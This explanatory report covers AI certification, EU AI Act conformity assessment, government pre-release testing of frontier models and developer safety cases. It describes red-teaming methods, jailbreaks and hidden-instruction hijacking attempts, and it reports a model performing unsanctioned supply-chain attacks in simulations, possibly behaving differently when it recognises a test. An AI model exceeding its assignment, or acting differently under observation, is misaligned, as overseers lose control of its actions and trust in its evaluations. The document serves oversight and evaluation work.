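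The evidence for the environmental standard, ISO 14001, is more encouraging, because pollution is closer to what the standard is for. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared the emissions of more than 3,000 American facilities and tried to correct for the fact that some had chosen to join. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even though ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limit on the harm itself. The comparison was possible because American factories have to report their toxic emissions, certified or not. A similar study of AI would need comparable records of errors or harm from certified and uncertified companies.

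## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and concerns the organisation. Once the EU AI Act's duties take effect, it will be illegal for a provider to sell certain AI systems without a conformity assessment of the system. For most of the uses the Act lists, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems. *Article 6*, the classification rule as published online by the European Commission, sets out two ways a system can fall into this category.

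One route to high-risk status depends on existing EU product law. An AI system is high-risk if that law requires a third party to assess a product before sale and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. For example, software that triggers a lift's emergency brake could qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

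The other is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for this exemption. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things about them, such as how well they are likely to do a job.

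The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's approval first. It has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The database will show who has claimed an exemption, which outsiders can't find out under New York's hiring law. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, but regulators can still ask for the full reasons.

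Providers also have little official guidance on where the boundaries are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were due by 2 February 2026, were still a draft open for comments in July.

### What the system has to meet

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15, whose current text appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Its training and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". It must write technical documentation showing how the system meets the requirements, build in automatic logging and tell customers how accurate the system is. The design must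 let people understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements contain no numbers, so the Act doesn't settle whether 85% accuracy is enough for a CV screener. Before testing, the company has to choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. That stops it from lowering a threshold after a bad score, but it could still pick a low one at the start.

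The Act is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company keep its certificate even if its software misses its own accuracy target. A provider can't lawfully put a high-risk system on the market unless the system meets the Act's requirements.

### Who makes the judgement

Article 43 determines who decides whether a system meets the requirements. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 43*, is accurate for the listed uses, but for regulated products it shows the text from before the EU changed it in July 2026.

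Under the article, the procedure depends on the type of system. If a system falls under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which cover lifts, toys, medical devices and other goods, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the use is also on the Annex III list. If no such law applies and the system is biometric, the provider may choose between assessing the system itself and hiring a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can issue itself. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Providers of all other systems on the Annex III list assess their systems themselves.

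| System | Procedure | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I | The product law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | A notified body, or the manufacturer where the product law allows it |
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body |
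| Any other use listed in Annex III | Annex VI | The provider |

"Internal control" is Annex VI's term for the provider's own check. DATUREX's *Annex VI*, a German data-protection firm's copy of the text, lists three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Annex VI doesn't require whoever carries out these checks to be independent of the team that built the system.

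Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise internal control because it requires only one check of the quality management system. They write in their own names but work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits certifiers and so may have an interest in more outside assessment. The Act's text confirms their point, since Annex VI contains nothing like the periodic audits that a notified body carries out.

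### What a notified body examines

The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* is much more demanding. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of each AI system. It can examine the training and test data where necessary and ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own.

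The notified body can request access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying the system and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. This protects trade secrets, but it could also mean that the notified body relies heavily on documents when it would learn more from a few days with the model.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body has to explain why. A provider whose training data was inadequate must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. It also audits the quality management system periodically and may retest the AI system during those audits.

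Authorities designate notified bodies for particular kinds of AI. The 2026 amendments added a list of codes for these designations, with separate entries for text-processing, image-processing and generative systems, among others. A firm that knows how to test face recognition is therefore not automatically allowed to assess a chatbot.

### The CV screener goes on sale

The fictional CV-screening system falls under employment in Annex III, and the company can't claim the exemption because the system profiles applicants. The system isn't biometric and none of the listed product laws covers it, so the procedure is internal control.

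Suppose the company builds the screener on another developer's language model. The two firms must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide, because the company is responsible for the finished system. The company sets a threshold of 85% accuracy, tests the screener on its 200 old applications and gets 90%. It checks for bias, writes the documentation and designs an interface that lets recruiters overrule each recommendation. An employee then goes through the three steps in Annex VI.

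If the employee is satisfied, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and it must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market (*Article 47*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The company then adds the CE marking, which toys and machines also carry. For software, this can be a digital mark in the interface. After registering itself and the screener in the EU database, the company can start selling.

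Nobody outside the company needs to have seen the test, the data or the software. The test used applications from only 20 jobs, so it doesn't show that the screener reaches 85% on future applications. An outside assessor might notice this problem, but under internal control the company has to notice it and be willing to delay the sale.

Customers can tell from the CE marking whether a notified body took part in the conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, that body's identification number must follow the marking. If the marking on a CV screener has no number, the company did the assessment itself.

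If the company later makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment, again by internal control. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as one. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count.

If a vendor sells the same screener in New York and the EU, its New York customers need an independent auditor every year, but only to calculate selection rates and impact ratios. The EU's requirements also cover data, accuracy, security and human oversight, but no independent person has to check any of them before sale.

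### Why missing standards matter

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria a company can check. Under the presumption of conformity, an authority has to accept that a company following a cited standard meets the requirements that standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Without a standard, a company has to justify its own interpretation of the law.

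So far, the presumption of conformity applies only to the provider's quality management system, which EN 18286 covers. The standards for the AI system itself were late and still unfinished in October 2026.

Because of this gap, a company that sells face recognition doesn't have the choice in Article 43, which depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements. The German engineering association VDE also says that providers of biometric systems need a notified body when the relevant standards or common specifications aren't available. It expects another draft standard, prEN 18285, to make notified bodies more consistent by specifying the types of evidence they need for each requirement.

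The CV company would use internal control with or without standards, but without them it has less guidance on what to check. For face recognition, a notified body has to assess the system when standards are missing. Publishing the remaining standards would give the CV company clearer guidance, but it would also let providers of biometric systems avoid the notified body.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that people still disagree about whether standards bodies can translate fundamental rights into technical requirements, and whether their process is open and democratic enough for the task. A committee can agree on how to measure the difference between two groups' selection rates, but it is much harder to defend letting the committee decide how large a difference society should accept.

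### The new timetable

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The postponing regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, which may be why accounts give different adoption dates.

| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
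| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, including deployers' fundamental rights impact assessments. It doesn't mention Article 43, which sets out the conformity assessment procedure, but nobody has to carry out that procedure yet because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

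Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose the CV company launches its screener in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The competitor has to do a conformity assessment, while the CV company can keep selling the same version to private employers without one. If the CV company designed the screener for public authorities, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

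The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and put off improvements afterwards. It may not last long for most AI software, which changes often. That will depend on how strictly the authorities interpret "significant" change.

### AI inside regulated products

The EU added the assessment of AI to existing product procedures so that manufacturers would not need two separate assessments. A company that makes a medical device containing AI can put all its evidence into one set of documents and deal with one assessor. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures in each product law and found that many are poorly suited to AI.

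Most EU product laws draw on a common set of procedures called modules. In Module B, a notified body examines a specimen or design of the product. In Module C, the manufacturer ensures that the products leaving the factory match it. This makes sense for a gas boiler, which should work much the same next year, but an AI system can get worse as it learns or as people use it differently, and its developers may be unable to predict its behaviour in every case. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection is therefore inconclusive, and that the assessor must also examine how the company monitors the system and responds to problems.

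Under the original Article 43, a product that went through Modules B and C needed no assessment of the provider's quality management system. The Commission proposed adding this assessment, but also deleting the rules on examining the system's data, tests and model. Jacobs and colleagues, writing before the text was final, warned that some assessors could then examine the organisation without examining its AI.

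The final text avoids both problems. The European Union added assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality management system, and kept the rules on data, tests and access to the model. It also confirmed that manufacturers who may assess their own products under a product law don't need a notified body just because the product contains high-risk AI. But they must apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, which they can't do until those exist.

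The amendments didn't fix how the Act classifies products. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law already requires third-party assessment, and most of those laws predate the AI Act. Adding AI could therefore make a product more dangerous without making it high-risk under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues are most worried about custom-made medical devices, such as software that informs treatment decisions where a mistake could kill the patient. Medical device law puts this software in the highest risk class but doesn't require third-party assessment, because it is custom-made and isn't an implant. The AI Act therefore doesn't treat it as high-risk, and none of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply. The ordinary medical device rules still apply, but they weren't written with AI in mind.

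The 2026 regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's procedure, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws.

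### Whether outsiders should check more systems

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop, so internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale were a reasonable first step. The Act's preamble adds that existing certifiers have experience with product safety, whereas many of the listed uses involve different kinds of risk. A firm that has inspected lifts for decades may know little about discrimination in hiring. If every listed system needed approval from a notified body and few bodies were qualified, good systems could also wait a long time.

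Article 43 allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But there will be no direct evidence of how well internal control works until providers have to use it.

Much depends on enforcement after sale. The Act's maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and smaller companies face whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for such a breach, which is enough to matter if it expects to get caught. New York's experience isn't encouraging, since city inspectors missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found.

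Many notified bodies are private firms, and scholars have criticised the Act for letting businesses assess the conformity of providers they have contracts with. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so a firm with a reputation for refusing certificates could lose customers. However, the provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around.

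The Act already contains two ways to loosen the tie between providers and the notified bodies that assess them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. The second way applies to systems supervised by the AI Office, a part of the Commission. These are systems built on a company's own general-purpose model or integrated into a very large online platform. If one of them needs a third-party assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment if the work is poor. The provider still pays, but the notified body answers to the Commission. The same arrangement could work for hiring software.

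Many companies complain that the duties are already excessive, and the EU partly agrees. The 2026 regulation describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", but attributes this to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. It allows small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, to write simpler technical documentation, and lets many small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system. If the late standards are the main problem, finishing them should remove much of the burden. It is too early to tell whether the requirements are excessive, because no provider has yet had to meet them.

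For the CV company, most of the cost comes from testing the screener and writing the documentation, which it must do even if nobody outside the company reads the result. Having authorities read some of these files would add little to that cost. If they inspected a random tenth of registered systems each year, a provider would have about a 41% chance of being inspected within five years. Providers would then have a much better reason to do the assessment properly, and the Commission would get evidence about whether internal control works.

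## Government testing of the most capable models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models often let a government test the models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. The two main testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its published tests carry the older name.

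Both institutes test mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking or making weapons, so a high score is usually a cause for concern.

### How a test works

To test an unreleased model, a government has to get it from the developer. CAISI does so through memoranda of understanding, whose main terms NIST (2026) listed in a March briefing. The memoranda give CAISI access both before and after release. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence to help it improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid CAISI's staff from attacking the model. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too, and that CAISI renegotiated the earlier ones.

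The developer can give testers the model as customers will use it or a version with some protections switched off. Many developers run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Testing with the classifiers on shows what an ordinary user could get, while testing with them off shows roughly what someone could do after finding a way around them.

CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, which includes the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These members supply expertise, and CAISI passes findings back to the national security agencies. AISI also tests models' hacking abilities, and it studies how well models persuade people and whether they stay within their instructions.

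The quickest method is an automated test, in which software sets the tasks and marks the results. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for example, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

In red-teaming, specialists attack the model and change their approach when an attack fails. CAISI has automated part of this work with a program that tries many attacks and refines the most successful ones. NIST explains that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they would be against an attacker who adapts.

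Trials with human users are slower and more expensive, but some harms depend on how people respond to a model. AISI ran experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain to study how conversational AI persuades people. Experiments of that size would be hard to arrange in the few weeks before a release.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June. CAISI could download the weights and run the model on its own servers without Z.ai's help. It first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science and mathematics.

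The table shows four of them, with scores for GLM-5.2, two Anthropic models (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
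| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 looks about as good as Opus 4.8 on the science questions but is 19 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination of the public benchmarks could explain part of the difference, but GLM-5.2 may also be worse at this kind of task.

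CAISI combined the benchmarks into a single scale, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

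In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known "jailbreaks" (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building working attacks without any stated malicious purpose. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made the model's safeguards look much stronger than they were.

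CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI's automated attacks needed more attempts against it than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. These results are more useful to an ordinary business than to a security agency, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI didn't test a version retrained this way.

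### AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks but couldn't say whether it would succeed against better-defended ones.

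AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no weakness planted for the model to find.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

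| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can now use the range to compare the strongest models only by how quickly or cheaply they complete it.

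GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. But every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so more runs would improve the estimate for that network and provide very little information about others. The CV test has the same limitation when many applications are for a single job. The 12 successes do establish that the model can break into at least one reasonably well-defended network without human help, which gives operators of similar networks reason to worry.

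A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. AISI stopped its April runs at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as the budget rose to that limit. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower". Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, within about a month, a newer version had completed that range in three of ten attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, though with so few attempts that difference could easily be due to chance.

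AISI also tests what models do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran it through simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the model's classifiers off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The real-world rate could differ, especially if the model recognised that it was being tested.

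### Whether two institutes agree

The international network of government testing bodies has run joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Because the exercises were mainly meant to develop shared methods, they are weak evidence of how often institutes working separately would reach the same verdict. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) still described the members' agreement on automated testing as "preliminary".

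CAISI's and AISI's separate tests of Chinese models allow a more direct comparison. CAISI's results put GLM-5.2 about four months behind an equally capable American model in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. These results agree reasonably closely, even though each institute chose its own tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but that figure covers overall ability, so it doesn't contradict AISI's.

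"Months behind" is a coarse measure, and evaluators agree less on individual scores. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If a law set a threshold of 80% on such a benchmark, two competent institutes could easily disagree on whether a model reached it.

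### What follows from a bad result

A developer that receives a worrying result can strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use the model, delay the release or go ahead anyway. Under CAISI's agreements, the results are meant to improve safeguards and testing methods. A published result can also warn potential victims. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

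AISI's results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that OpenAI defines itself. OpenAI gave the model that rating at launch and released it with safeguards, about two weeks before AISI published its findings on 1 December. Whether the release was reasonable depends largely on how well those safeguards work, which the Zero Energy test couldn't measure because AISI had switched them off. To judge a release, a government also needs to test the version the public will use.

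### The American framework in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes its two main parts. Federal agencies must improve their own cybersecurity, and developers of the most advanced models can join a voluntary process that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days.

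The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

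Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approval for releases.

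In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress makes the same charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describing the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

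The critics' description seems fair, even though the administration can reply that the order imposes no licence and that developers agreed to take part. A developer considering a refusal knows that the Commerce Department has already forced one company to withdraw its best models. The arrangement also lacks some of the protections of an ordinary licence, such as published criteria and a known way to appeal. The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Developers outside the process therefore can't tell what result would get a model restricted, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

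The government has reasons to keep some details of its tests secret. A detailed list of the hacking tasks that worry it could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But officials could publish the kinds of ability they test, the deadlines and the grounds for a restriction without revealing the tasks.

### Britain's voluntary access

AISI can't block a release, and it depends on developers, most of them American, to provide their models. That dependence became a problem in September 2026. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the reported reason, which was to make sure US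 systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release a month later. Britain had lost early access to some models at a foreign government's request, and regained it when that government withdrew the request. A British law requiring tests before sale in Britain would strengthen AISI's position, although developers could respond by launching there later.

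| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements, under a framework the government hasn't published | Voluntary, and open to pressure from Washington |
| Power over a release | Export controls, held by the Commerce Department | None for AISI |
| Security expertise | National security agencies in the TRAINS taskforce | National Cyber Security Centre |
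| Published results | CAISI had stopped publishing by November 2026 | AISI still publishes detailed results |

### What a government tester has and lacks

Government testers can use classified knowledge, which most private evaluators can't. Testers can better judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon if they know what real weapons programmes found difficult. Much of that information is secret, and publishing it to justify a verdict could do more harm than the model. Intelligence agencies also know which systems hostile states are trying to break into, so they can help choose realistic hacking tests.

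The other advantage of government testing is legal power. A private evaluator can only publish a warning or stop working with a developer. CAISI doesn't impose export controls itself, but it is part of the department that does.

CAISI is very small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was running it as acting director. Even OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

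According to the same story, officials recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since an agency can gain influence while losing some freedom to publish unwelcome results.

CAISI's stated aims combine testing with industrial policy. NIST says they include supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". CAISI therefore has an interest in American models comparing well with Chinese ones. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't look slanted, because CAISI credited the model with resisting hijacking and AISI's separate work supports the finding on hacking ability. Outsiders could check for bias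 only because both institutes published their results.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials implemented the June order. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, so the pause may not have covered Chinese models at first. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

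AISI is better funded and more open, but it is less independent of the companies it tests than a regulator with legal powers would be. If it annoys a developer, the developer can withhold its next model. But in September AISI published the unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November.

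## Risk reports and safety cases written by developers

A government institute can tell a developer that its model broke into a simulated network, but the developer still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. To justify a release, it has to argue that the risk is acceptable, given the test results, its safeguards and the model's likely users. Developers increasingly publish these arguments as risk reports. A safety case is a more formal version of such an argument.

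### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition from safety engineering, in which a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Carmakers and healthcare providers already use safety cases. Developers are supposed to start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

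A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this model adds little to a novice's ability to cause biological harm". The developer breaks that claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each one, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claims. The developer also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if correct. Many safety cases include a diagram of the argument, often in Goal Structuring Notation.

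Here is a small, invented case for the biology claim.

| Sub-claim | Study | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Novices mostly need help with planning and laboratory work | Interviews with experts and a review of past attempts | Attackers would take a route the experts have thought of |
| The model adds little to their planning | Novices write plans with or without the model, and experts grade them blind | The graders can tell a workable plan from a bad one |
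| The model adds little to their laboratory work | Novices attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills, with or without the model | Participants use the model about as well as a determined attacker would |
| The public will get a model no more helpful than the tested one | Repeat tests on the final version | Later updates won't change the result |

The top claim depends on all four sub-claims. If a reader is 90% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, the reader should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). A case can therefore leave a lot of doubt about its conclusion even when each sub-claim is likely to be true.

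Suppose the developer defines "little" as less than ten percentage points in the laboratory trial. Six of 100 novices with only the internet complete the tasks, compared with eight of 100 who also have the model. The difference is two points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +9, so the upper end of the interval is just below the limit. The limit itself can be challenged, because an increase of nine points would fall within it but more than double the novices' success rate.

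The developer then reads the chat logs and finds that most participants asked the model a few questions on the first day and never used it again. The numbers are the same, but they now provide very little evidence about someone who would spend weeks learning to get useful answers. Without the laboratory sub-claim, the top claim has no adequate support, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

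The developer repeats the trial after giving participants a day's training in using the model. This time 22 of 100 participants succeed with the model and 6 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 16 points, with an interval from about 7 to 25. This result doesn't quite prove that the true difference exceeds ten points, but the developer can no longer claim that it is ten points or less.

The planning study may well have the same problem if its participants had no training either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a register of defeaters for a worked safety case. One entry records this kind of weakness, in which two claims rest on the same evaluation method and so don't support each other as independent evidence would. Each entry names the part of the argument in doubt and whether the doubt is still open. The paper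 treats an open defeater as a sign of where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, not as evidence that the case will fail. According to the paper, no further evidence can settle one serious doubt, about how long-term use of AI agents might change employees' behaviour.

Anthropic had to give up an argument of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, because the model did better on its evaluations. It added protections as a precaution. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work, which requires new assumptions, including that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this assumption failed for eleven months for chats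 with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in its August 2026 risk report.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show they comply. Providers that follow its Safety and Security chapter write two main documents.

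The framework sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks from all its models, including the levels of risk it will accept. The model report applies the framework to one model. The company must justify why that model's risks are acceptable, state its safety margin and describe the conditions that would invalidate the justification. This is close to a safety case with its defeaters, although the company can choose the format.

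Companies that sign the code must also have independent external evaluators test the model. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Besides the requirements on validity and reproducibility, the code calls for evaluators to draw out as much of a model's capability as a realistic attacker could, a standard the first biology trial would not have met.

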